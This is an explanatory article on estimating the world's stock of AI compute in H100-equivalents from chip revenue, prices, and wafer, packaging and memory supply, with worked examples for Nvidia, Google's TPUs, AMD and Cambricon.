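# Estimating Stocks of AI Compute and Counts of Frontier-Scale Systems from Production and Supply Data

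## What is a stock of AI compute, and how is it measured?

A stock of AI compute is the total processing capacity, at a given date, of the chips built for training and running AI models. It grows as new chips arrive and shrinks as old ones leave service. No authority registers AI chips, and companies seldom publish how many they sell or use. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by the research institute Epoch AI, and it did so in gigawatts of electrical power. The public therefore has to rely on estimates. The fullest set is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that combines company accounts, prices and press reports into quarterly sales figures for each major chip.

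Estimates of the world's stock of AI compute have to start from chip production and sales data, because direct counts of machines are incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted large clusters directly and captured only 10–20% of existing capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites. Calculating either percentage requires a world total, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* took its total from estimates of chip production and sales.

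Estimates of AI compute stocks matter for policy and forecasting. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose requirements on models whose training exceeds a stated amount of computation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of AI progress, projected that the world's stock would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. If the starting figure in such a forecast is half the true one, the final figure will also be half what it should be.

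### Chips, dies and operations

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialized for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The best known are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon's Trainium. A finished chip is a package containing one or more dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, which hold the data. Epoch AI's breakdown of component costs also includes the packaging process that joins the dies and memory, and the substrate and board underneath.

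Counting dies instead of packages can double a chip count. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Each Blackwell package holds two dies, and Epoch AI interprets the 6 million as a count of dies, equivalent to 3 million packages. On that reading, Nvidia had shipped fewer Blackwell packages than Hopper packages, although Huang's figures suggest the opposite at face value.

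The word "compute" can mean either a rate, the number of operations a chip could perform each second at full speed, or a quantity, the number of operations it actually performed over some period. Engineers write the rate as FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) and the quantity as FLOP, and the two are easy to confuse in print. A stock of compute is a rate, while the computation used to train a model and the thresholds in regulation are quantities. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so it could perform at most 1.7 × 10^20 operations in a day. A thousand H100s could perform as many operations in ten days as ten thousand could in one day, though the second stock is ten times as large. Converting a stock to a quantity requires the running time and the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice.

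### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much for a plain count to mean a great deal. The usual remedy is to express every chip as a multiple of the H100, which was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10^15)

where the divisor is the H100's own specification, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives it. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication, without the shortcut of skipping zeros that some advertised figures assume. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times that of the H100, or some 4.6 × 10^15 operations per second. One million TPUv7s therefore amount to 2.3 million H100e.

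The ratios below follow from dividing H100e by units in the quarterly sales table that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (cut down for the Chinese market) | Nvidia | 0.15 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 0.20 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | about 0.35 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 |
| H100, H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
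| MI300X | AMD | 1.3 |
| TPU v7 | Google | 2.3 |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Nvidia | 2.5 |
| MI355X | AMD | 2.5 |

The range is about seventeenfold. Growth figures also depend on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of TPUs from Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, rose by about 65% in number in the third quarter of 2026 but doubled in computing power, because the mix had shifted to more powerful chips.

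Measuring compute in peak 8-bit operations is a sensible convention. Most large developers now use 8-bit numbers both to train models and to run them, and choosing another width would usually leave the ratios between chips about the same, because halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Where a chip cannot work at 8 bits, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the chip's 16-bit figure instead. The specifications of some chips are also uncertain. Published 16-bit ratings of Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, and since no 8-bit rating of the 910C is public, Epoch AI assumes that it is twice the 16-bit rating. The H100e total for Huawei would therefore be uncertain even if the number of chips were known exactly.

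The larger weakness of measuring chips by peak operations is that it leaves out how much memory they have, how fast that memory delivers data (its bandwidth) and how quickly chips pass data to one another. To produce each new word, a language model has to read a large quantity of stored numbers, and the arithmetic units may sit idle while memory delivers them. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, yet each counts as one H100e. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance between computation, bandwidth and memory capacity varies substantially from one use of AI agents to another, so no single alternative unit would suit them all. Ranking the same chips by memory bandwidth instead of peak operations can change their order, with slower processors that have fast memory moving up. A country or company that owns many such chips will look larger as a provider of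 AI services than as a trainer of models.

Software widens the gap further. According to Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a model designed for Hopper chips might not make full use of AMD's chips, or even of Nvidia's own Blackwell. Real workloads almost never reach peak performance on any of these chips.

A benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and hardware, shows how far measured performance can differ from what the H100e implies. It replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents on a system and finds how many agents the system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of measured power. In the first results, reported by Forkast, a rack of 72 Nvidia B300 chips served 91,507 agents per megawatt, while a machine with eight AMD MI355X chips served 3,551. That is a 26-fold difference between chips with nearly the same H100e and the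 same rated power of 1,400 watts. Some of the difference is probably due to tuning, since AMD had not submitted a machine and Artificial Analysis set one up itself. But the H100e also fails to capture large differences between chips from the same company. Nvidia figures relayed by Wccftech give 57.5 agents per chip for the newer generation and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of about 41, compared with 2.5 by H100e. Such workloads place heavy demands on memory, because a long session produces a growing record that the system must keep readily accessible and, as SemiAnalysis explains, move efficiently between machines.

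These differences also affect aggregate estimates. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference (running a finished model) performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI cautions that the H100e remains most accurate for training, where arithmetic is typically the bottleneck. It is a decent measure of how much model training a stock could support, but a poor measure of how many users or agents the stock could serve.

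### From deliveries to a stock

With a common unit in hand, the accounting is simple:

stock now = earlier stock + deliveries − retirements

Deliveries and retirements are flows, measured per period, and the stock is the amount accumulated by a given date. For example, summing the January 2026 table shows that the chip designers Epoch AI tracks sold about 5.0 million H100e from the start of 2022 through September 2024, and another 11.6 million over the next twelve months. The table sets retirements at zero, so the stock at the end of September 2025 comes to about 16.5 million H100e.

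Which chips are included in a stock depends on the stage at which they are counted. After a chip leaves the packaging line, it may take weeks or months to reach a buyer, and longer to start running in a data center with power and cooling. Epoch AI aims to count delivered chips, which are ready for installation but not necessarily online, but the evidence does not always allow this. Its TPU figures count chips that Broadcom has manufactured, while its Amazon figures rely on a company statement from February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. A world total therefore mixes stages to some extent, and it would differ from a count of installed chips based on satellite images even if both were correct.

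The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but much of it serves other organizations. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute, and much of Google's is not available to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind. A chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI uses can appear in both companies' totals, so adding compute owned to compute used would count it twice.

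### What fast growth does to the arithmetic

The retirements term in the identity is hard to estimate because there is hardly any data on it. Epoch AI thinks chips probably last three to six years. Because sales have grown fast, the choice of lifespan within that range has very little effect on the estimated stock, though it would have a large effect if sales were steady.

If sales of AI compute have long grown by a constant factor g each year, cumulative sales grow by the same factor, so the share of all compute ever sold that is more than T years old is g^−T. In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated g at 3.3 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) from a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022. At that rate, 70% of all compute ever sold was sold in the last twelve months (1 − 1/3.3), and 0.8% is more than four years old (1/3.3^4). If every chip failed after exactly four years, the stock would be less than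 1% smaller than cumulative sales.

The 70% can be checked, since the quarterly table does not assume smooth growth. Of its 16.5 million H100e at the end of September 2025, the 11.6 million from the previous twelve months make up 70%. (The table has too many Amazon chips, which Epoch's methodology has since corrected, but taking out the excess moves the share by less than a point.)

The same formula covers delays. If chips take three months to go from delivery to installation, the installed stock today equals the delivered stock three months ago, and the delivered stock is larger by a factor of 3.3^0.25, or 1.35. Newspapers might report both figures under the same name, even though the delay alone makes them differ by 35%. In the table, the delivered total rose by a similar 31% between the end of June and the end of September 2025. A three-month delay therefore affects the estimate far more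 than the disagreement over how long chips last.

Growth has since slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. It also found some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but this was not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. The table below repeats the arithmetic with the newer rate and, for comparison, a much lower one.

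| Growth per year | Share from the last 12 months | Share over 4 years old | Excess of delivered over installed stock, 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 70% | 0.8% | 35% |
| 2.5× | 60% | 2.6% | 26% |
| 1.5× | 33% | 20% | 11% |

At 2.5-fold growth, it is still safe to ignore retirements and equate the stock with cumulative sales. Even if all chips failed after three years, at the short end of the likely range, retirements would remove only about 6% of the total. At 1.5-fold growth this is no longer safe, because it would overstate the stock by a quarter if chips lasted four years.

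The formula assumes constant growth, but growth was faster in 2023 than afterwards. After a slowdown, the stock keeps growing faster than the flow for a while because the base of old chips is small. Sales in the third quarter of 2025 were 2.9 times those of a year earlier, while the stock had grown 3.3-fold. A growth rate is therefore hard to use without a note on whether it describes additions or the total. The shares also refer to computing power, not the number of chips. Old chips are weaker (an A100 counts as a third of an H100), so they make up more of the chips in service than of the compute. Retirements therefore matter more when counting devices, e.g. to track them physically.

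A chip that is no longer used to train frontier models stays in the stock until it is retired, and it may well go on to serve customers or train smaller models. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

### The world total

Epoch AI released the first edition of its sales database on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the worldwide total at more than 15 million H100e, a figure that people still cite but that is now out of date. Epoch AI's later methodology puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e, with more than 10 million of that sold in 2025. Part of the increase is due to the January data ending in late October 2025 for Nvidia and early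 November for Google's chips. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year rises by about 8% a month, so a total that omits the last two months of the year will be noticeably low.

By coincidence, the number of chips shipped by the five largest designers by the end of 2025 is also about 20 million, according to Epoch AI. The average chip therefore had about as much computing power as one H100, with the many less powerful TPUs and Trainiums offsetting the Blackwells.

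The 20 million H100e total counts all deliveries, including any chips since retired. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100e would have been running at the turn of the year. But the total omits Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi line, and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI believes these make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it calls its research on them limited. The total also excludes consumer graphics cards, which some people use for AI. Most of the 90% intervals for tracked chips span about a factor of two, so the total is not precise to the nearest million.

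Estimating the stock for late 2026 requires extrapolation. The January table lists about 9.7 million H100e sold in the first three quarters of 2025. If sales in the same months of 2026 were 2.5 times as large, they added about 24 million, bringing the delivered stock to around 44 million at the end of September 2026. Applying the 2.6-fold annual growth in 8-bit compute to the September 2025 stock of 16.5 million gives 43 million. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both calculations use the same sales data. The order of magnitude is at least plausible, since Broadcom's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, slightly more than all the tracked designers together sold in the last quarter of 2024.

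AI 2027 forecasts tenfold growth to 100 million H100e by December 2027, which implies a starting stock of 10 million in March 2025. The quarterly table sums to 9.6 million for that date. To grow from about 43 million in September 2026 to 100 million by December 2027, the stock would have to roughly double each year, which is slower than the current trend.

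## How are chip counts worked out from sales revenue?

Most of the sales figures behind these totals began as sums of money. Listed companies have to publish their revenue every quarter, and to get from revenue to chips an estimator calculates, for each chip model,

units sold = revenue × hardware share × share of that model ÷ average selling price

The revenue figure covers the division that sells AI chips. The hardware share is the fraction of that revenue from physical equipment rather than software or cloud services, and the model's share is the fraction of hardware revenue from one chip model. If a division earns $10 billion, 95% of it from hardware, and half of the hardware revenue comes from a chip that sells for $25,000, the company sold 190,000 of those chips.

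Companies usually publish only the revenue, so the other three inputs are estimates. An error in the price causes an error of similar size in the count, so a price that is 10% too high makes the count 9% too low. Errors in the chip models' shares of revenue partly cancel in the total, because revenue wrongly credited to one model is missing from another.

### Nvidia's revenue

Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which sells more AI chips than any other company. These estimates start from Nvidia's data center revenue, which covers all its mainstream AI chips. Until early 2026 Nvidia divided this revenue into compute (processors and servers) and networking (the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips), and Epoch AI uses only the compute part. Leaving out networking makes more difference than it used to, because networking's share of data center revenue rose from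 11% in the fiscal year to January 2025 to 20% in the quarter to April 2026. For that quarter, NVIDIA (2026) reported $14.8 billion from networking and $60.4 billion from compute, so treating the whole $75.2 billion as chip sales would overcount by about a quarter.

Compute revenue still includes some software and cloud services, which made up about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI therefore estimates that hardware accounts for 95–99% of compute revenue.

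Nvidia does not regularly break down its sales by chip, but its executives say a lot about the mix when they present results. Epoch AI uses these remarks to estimate that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter. This coarse breakdown groups the H200 with the H100 and the B100 with the B200. It also counts sales of the L40, a lesser data center chip, as zero, although one analyst had forecast $2–3 billion of L40 sales for 2023.

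### What Nvidia earns per chip

The price in the formula should be Nvidia's own compute revenue per chip shipped. Press reports more often give the price a customer paid for a complete server, which can be much higher per GPU. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. When Nvidia sells the whole server, its revenue is closer to the higher figure. But many customers buy from Dell or Supermicro, which add the other parts themselves, and on those sales Nvidia earns only the price of the GPUs. One 2023 article estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia made up a fifth of its data center revenue. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that parts other than GPUs accounted for less than 10%.

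Large buyers pay less than list price because they get bulk discounts. In a small sample of public listings that Epoch AI collected, H100 servers cost about $35,000 per GPU. By 2025, SemiAnalysis thought that the largest cloud companies were paying $190,000 for an eight-GPU server, or under $24,000 per GPU with everything included. These companies buy so many GPUs that the average price is closer to what they pay than to the list price.

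The best single piece of evidence on Hopper prices is Jensen Huang's statement that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China. That works out to $25,000 each, though both numbers look rounded. Epoch AI attributes a total of about $126 billion in compute revenue to Hopper, which would mean a higher price or more chips. Its price ranges are therefore somewhat higher than those in press reports: $27,000–35,000 for 2023, $25,000–32,000 for 2024 and $22,000–30,000 for 2025.

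Blackwell is harder to price because most of it goes into NVL72 racks, cabinets that hold 72 GPUs along with processors and networking equipment. SemiAnalysis puts a rack of B200s at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. That includes some networking revenue, which the estimate has already excluded. Networking was 18% of Nvidia's data center revenue at the time. This share also covers equipment outside the racks, so it is a rough ceiling on the deduction. Deducting all of it leaves $36,000–40,000 per GPU. Huang had said in March 2024 that a B200 on its own would cost $30,000–40,000. Epoch AI uses $33,000–42,000, after what it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range.

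Mid-cycle upgrades raise chip prices within a generation. At $10–20 a gigabyte, the H200's extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000, and to keep its gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia would have to charge some $4,000 for it. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, which by the same reasoning adds about $6,000 to the price. Prices for whole racks suggest a premium of 10–20%, and Epoch AI estimates the B300's price at $38,000–49,000. Using the B200's price after the B300 took over would make the chip count too high.

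### One quarter worked through

The quarter from August to October 2025 is the most recent for which published sources cover every input. NVIDIA (2025) reported data center revenue of $51.2 billion, of which $43.03 billion came from compute, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Assuming that hardware made up 97% of compute revenue, the middle of the range, gives $41.7 billion. Hopper chips brought in about $2 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, and the H20, the version for China, brought in only about $50 million, which is small enough to ignore. The remaining $39.7 billion came from Blackwell. The B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue, or $26.5 billion, and the B200 for the other $13.2 billion.

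| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Units at low price | Units at middle price | Units at high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | $2.0 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 91,000 | 78,000 | 67,000 |
| B200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 401,000 | 356,000 | 315,000 |
| B300 | $26.5 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 697,000 | 614,000 | 541,000 |
| Total | $41.7 billion | | 1,189,000 | 1,048,000 | 923,000 |
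| Total in H100e | | | 2.8 million | 2.5 million | 2.2 million |

The middle price is the geometric mean of the two ends of the price range. Nvidia therefore sold about a million AI chips in the quarter, give or take 12 or 13%.

Price is the largest source of error. Moving the hardware share to either end of its range changes the total by about 2%, and so does assuming that the B300 made up half of Blackwell revenue instead of two-thirds. The low and high columns assume that every price is wrong in the same direction. If the price errors were independent, a Monte Carlo model would give a range of roughly 9% either way. They are probably not independent, because the same doubts about networking and about who assembles the racks apply to both Blackwell chips.

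The mix matters more when the chips differ more. The next table shows what a billion dollars of revenue represents at the middle prices for 2025.

| Chip | Middle price | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $11,400 | 88,000 | 13,000 |
| H100, H200 | $25,600 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| B200 | $37,200 | 27,000 | 67,000 |
| B300 | $43,200 | 23,000 | 58,000 |

A mistake about the mix of chips sold can leave the number of chips looking reasonable but the total in H100e badly wrong, or the reverse. If an estimator credits the H100 with a billion dollars that came from the B200, they overcount chips by 12,000 but undercount computing power by 28,000 H100e. The H20 is the extreme case. It brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, about 13% of compute revenue. At $11,400 each, that is some 400,000 chips, with a combined computing power of only 60,000 H100e.

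Converting fiscal quarters to calendar quarters adds a smaller error. Nvidia's quarter ended on 26 October, so most of it falls in the third calendar quarter and the rest in the fourth. Epoch AI divides the sales between calendar quarters as if they had arrived at a constant rate, so when sales are rising, it counts some chips in the earlier quarter that were sold in the later one.

Dies can be double-counted when a price per chip is calculated by dividing revenue by a chip count from Nvidia. On NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), in May 2025, the company equated 1,000 NVL72 racks with 72,000 GPUs, so "GPU" then meant a package, which contains two dies. Five months later, Huang gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which Epoch AI interprets as dies. If that is right, dividing Blackwell revenue by 6 million would give half the true price per package, and using that price for later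 quarters would double the estimated number of packages. The term was still ambiguous on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), when the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy 2 million more GPUs, which could mean packages or dies.

### Why the quarters of 2026 are harder

In May 2026, NVIDIA began dividing its data center revenue between hyperscalers and all other customers, which does not separate chips from networking equipment. We can still infer that split for the quarter to July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion, and Kress said that networking revenue had grown 18% since the previous quarter. This implies about $17.5 billion in networking revenue and $71.5 billion in compute revenue.

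*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware) gives data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. If networking again made up a fifth, compute brought in about $86 billion, twice as much as in the quarter used in the worked example. The number of chips sold did not necessarily double, because nearly $20 billion of the revenue came from Vera Rubin, the platform after Blackwell, and Epoch AI's published price ranges stop at the B300.

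Compute revenue has also become more mixed. Nvidia has begun to sell its Vera processors on their own, and a count of AI chips should leave these out because they are general-purpose processors. Chips based on designs from Groq, a start-up whose technology Nvidia took over, do run AI models, but they will need their own price and performance rating. Sales of older chips have reappeared as well. AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings* lists $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the October quarter, when a simple model would have included no Hopper sales.

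The hardware share of revenue may also fall. Under agreements that Kress described in August 2026, Nvidia guarantees smaller cloud companies a minimum income from part of a site and takes a share of what they earn above it. This rental income adds revenue without adding chips, and Kress expects it to reach billions of dollars in the medium to long term. Nvidia also plans to raise prices in its fiscal year 2028, which begins in early 2027, but has not disclosed by how much, according to Tom's Hardware. Until it does, estimates that apply the old prices to later revenue will overstate the number of chips.

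### Google's TPUs

Google has no equivalent of Nvidia's chip revenue. It uses its TPUs in its own services and rents them to cloud customers, so its accounts show revenue from services and rentals rather than chip sales. However, Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which turns Google's high-level design into a physical one and orders the manufacturing from TSMC. Broadcom's revenue can therefore replace Nvidia's in the formula.

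Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its fiscal year 2024 and almost exactly $20 billion in 2025, including networking chips. Its executives have said that custom AI chips make up roughly 65–70% of the total, which gives $8–8.5 billion for 2024 and, at 65%, $13 billion for 2025. The next step is to estimate Google's share. Meta, the only other large customer in 2024, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI relies on estimates that Google accounted for about 90%, or roughly $12 billion. Google's capital spending provides a check. It rose by about 75% that year, and if Google's purchases from Broadcom rose at the same rate, they came to $12–13 billion. Broadcom's revenue from Google is therefore known to within 10% or so.

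The price is much less certain. As neither company publishes it, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to manufacture, by adding up the logic die, memory, packaging and remaining hardware, and then infers the price from Broadcom's gross margin:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The margin is a fraction of the price. At a 60% margin, cost is 40% of the price, so a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500 (a 60% mark-up on cost would give only $1,600). Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible.

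| Broadcom's gross margin | Price of a chip that costs $1,000 | Chips per $1 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 | 500,000 |
| 60% | $2,500 | 400,000 |
| 65% | $2,857 | 350,000 |

Compared with the central case, the count is 25% higher at a 50% margin and 12.5% lower at 65%. The evidence on the margin is mostly hints. In early 2024, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then around 75%. Broadcom's remarks in 2025 suggested a lower margin, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. When someone on a 2026 earnings call suggested 45–50%, Tan firmly rejected it and said that the AI business's margin would be fairly consistent with that of Broadcom's other semiconductors, which suggests 60–65%.

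Inferring a price from costs works less well for Nvidia because errors in the margin affect the chip count more when the margin is high. An error of one percentage point changes the count by 2.5% at a 60% margin and by 4% at Nvidia's 75%. Epoch AI tried the method on the B200, which costs about $6,400 to make, and estimated a price of $25,000–32,000, mostly below the range it adopted from reported prices.

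For TPUs, the mix of models is a larger problem than the margin. The median prices are $4,100 for the v6e, $6,000 for the v5p and $12,000 for the v7, so Google's $12 billion in 2025 would have bought 2.9 million v6e chips, 2 million v5p chips or a million v7 chips. The actual count depends heavily on the proportions of each, and Google and the press have published little about them. Epoch AI bases its mix on launch dates, industry reports and conversations with TPU experts. Production tends to switch quickly from one TPU to its successor, without the long overlap common at Nvidia, which makes the mix easier to estimate. The v6e replaced the v5e this way at the end of 2024. But training chips have their own series, so two models are usually in production at once, and their shares of the spending remain largely a matter of judgment.

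At these prices, Google gets far more computing power for its money than Nvidia's customers do. A v7 at $12,000 provides 2.3 H100e, or about $5,200 per H100e, against roughly $17,000 for a B300. This comparison slightly overstates Google's advantage, because the v7 price covers only the chip module and Google also pays to design the chip's architecture itself. Because of the price difference, comparing spending on TPUs with spending on Nvidia chips understates Google's share of the world's compute by a factor of about three. The total in H100e also depends on how quickly the v7 replaced its predecessors. The v5e cost about $13,500 per H100e, so assigning too much of Google's spending to it would overestimate the number of chips and underestimate their total compute.

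As the v7 comes to account for most of the spending, errors in the assumed mix of models will probably matter less and errors in the v7's price will matter more. One semiconductor research firm put that price at $8,000 and one analyst put it at $13,000. The same revenue represents 50% more chips at $8,000 than at $12,000. Google's purchases will also become harder to separate out as Broadcom takes on other large customers. HSBC expected Google to provide 78% of Broadcom's custom chip revenue in 2026, down from around 90%.

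### AMD and Cambricon

AMD, like Nvidia, sells its Instinct AI chips to outside customers, but it reports their revenue together with that of its EPYC server CPUs. Instinct revenue is known well only for 2024, when AMD said it exceeded $5 billion. Most of that came from the MI300X, whose reported prices range from $10,000, which Microsoft is thought to pay, to $15,000. If all $5 billion had come from the MI300X, AMD would have sold between 333,000 and 500,000 of them. Price is therefore the main source of error for 2024, mostly because of a large customer's discount.

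AMD's Instinct revenue became uncertain in 2025. Export controls stopped sales of a version for China, demand for the new MI325X was weak, and then the MI350 series sold well. AMD's data center revenue in the third quarter was $4.34 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes $1.7–2.4 billion to Instinct. MI350 chips cost $22,000–30,000 each, depending on the model. If all the Instinct revenue came from that series, AMD sold between 57,000 and 109,000 chips that quarter. Revenue and price each contribute a factor of about 1.4 to this range, so more detailed price reports would remove only about half of the uncertainty.

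By contrast, Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, states in its annual report how many units it sold, which was 117,436 across all products in 2025. Nearly all the revenue came from one AI chip, the Siyuan 590, but the total also includes small, cheap chips for use in devices. Epoch AI estimates the number of device chips by dividing their revenue (3.39 million yuan) by an average price of 471 yuan, which gives about 7,200 and leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s. That price rests on a slightly shaky assumption about 2024, that the roughly 13,900 units Cambricon sold beyond what it made that year were all device chips. The error is unlikely to be large, though, because the number of Siyuan 590s cannot exceed the 117,436 units sold.

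Cambricon's figures also allow a test of the revenue method, because the number of chips it sold is nearly known. Its AI chips brought in 6.48 billion yuan in 2025, or about 58,800 yuan each. Press reports in September of that year put the market price at 60,000–80,000 yuan. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 81,000–108,000 chips. Even the top of that range is too low, and the bottom is 27% too low. Bulk discounts are a likely reason. The average price in 2024, when Cambricon sold mostly to one customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, was about 46,600 yuan. Using that price gives 139,000 chips, or 26% too many.

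The estimate of how much compute Cambricon sold in 2025 depends on the speed of the Siyuan 590, which sources rate differently. Epoch AI uses 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes each chip equal to 0.26 H100e and 2025 sales about 29,000 H100e. Other sources rate the chip at 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Doubling that to convert it to 8 bits would give 0.35 H100e per chip and a total of 38,000 H100e. This disagreement over speed is several times larger than the remaining uncertainty about the number of chips sold.

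## What limits do wafers, packaging and memory set on production?

The supply of parts limits how many chips can be built, so it gives a second way to estimate the number of chips. Because this method starts from production instead of revenue, it includes chips that a company has made but not yet sold.

Production starts with logic wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimeters across. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, forms dozens of identical dies on each wafer. Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM by stacking memory dies. TSMC then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with short, dense wiring, in a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), conventional packaging cannot fit enough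 connections between logic and memory for a modern AI chip. TSMC assembles many packages on one wafer of interposers before separating them, so analysts also measure packaging capacity in wafers, but these CoWoS wafers are separate from the logic wafers.

The number of chips cannot exceed the smallest of three ceilings:

- usable logic dies ÷ dies per chip
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- packaging wafers × chips per wafer × packaging yield

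If there are enough dies for 12 million chips, enough memory for 5 million and enough packaging capacity for 6 million, the industry can make only 5 million chips. When a package fails, its logic dies and memory are usually lost too, so a low packaging yield (the fraction of packages that work) wastes all three inputs.

### How the supply of each part is estimated

Logic wafer production can be estimated from TSMC's accounts, which break down wafer revenue by manufacturing process. Current AI chips use the 5-nanometer family (which includes the process sold as "4 nm") or the newer 3-nanometer family. Epoch AI divides the revenue from each family by an estimated price per wafer, then by TSMC's share of world capacity, about 90%, to estimate worldwide production. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, which implies about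 445,000 worldwide. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's shipments that quarter at 385,000, and its figures for the other quarters are 6–13% lower than Epoch AI's. The difference may arise because Epoch AI uses a single price for the whole year, while actual prices vary by customer and version of the process. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 1.4 million 3 nm wafers and 2.4 million 5 nm wafers worldwide in 2025.

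Memory makers do not publish how many HBM stacks they sell, and they do not consistently report their HBM revenue. Epoch AI therefore estimates the size of the whole HBM market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share. For example, SK Hynix said that HBM made up 40% of its revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory, in the last quarter of 2024, and the research firm Counterpoint estimates the market shares. Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual totals, which it checks against Micron's statements that the market was worth about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

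Packaging has the weakest evidence, because TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity. Industry analysts estimate that TSMC could process 35,000–40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 per month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that capacity rose linearly between those dates. Total capacity for 2025 is then twelve times the average of the two monthly figures, which gives 600,000 wafers from the low estimates and 690,000 from the high ones.

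### The ceilings for 2025

Epoch AI works out how many chips fit on a CoWoS wafer by laying out each chip's dies and memory stacks, estimating the size of the interposer, and counting how many interposers fit. Its cost figures imply about 16 working Blackwell chips per wafer. It prices a wafer of the CoWoS version used for Blackwell at $17,000. Packaging made up 16% of spending on chip components in 2025, and 16% of the B200's manufacturing cost of about $6,400 is roughly $1,000 per chip. Hopper chips are smaller, and about 28 fit on a wafer, according to the packaging study discussed at the end of this section.

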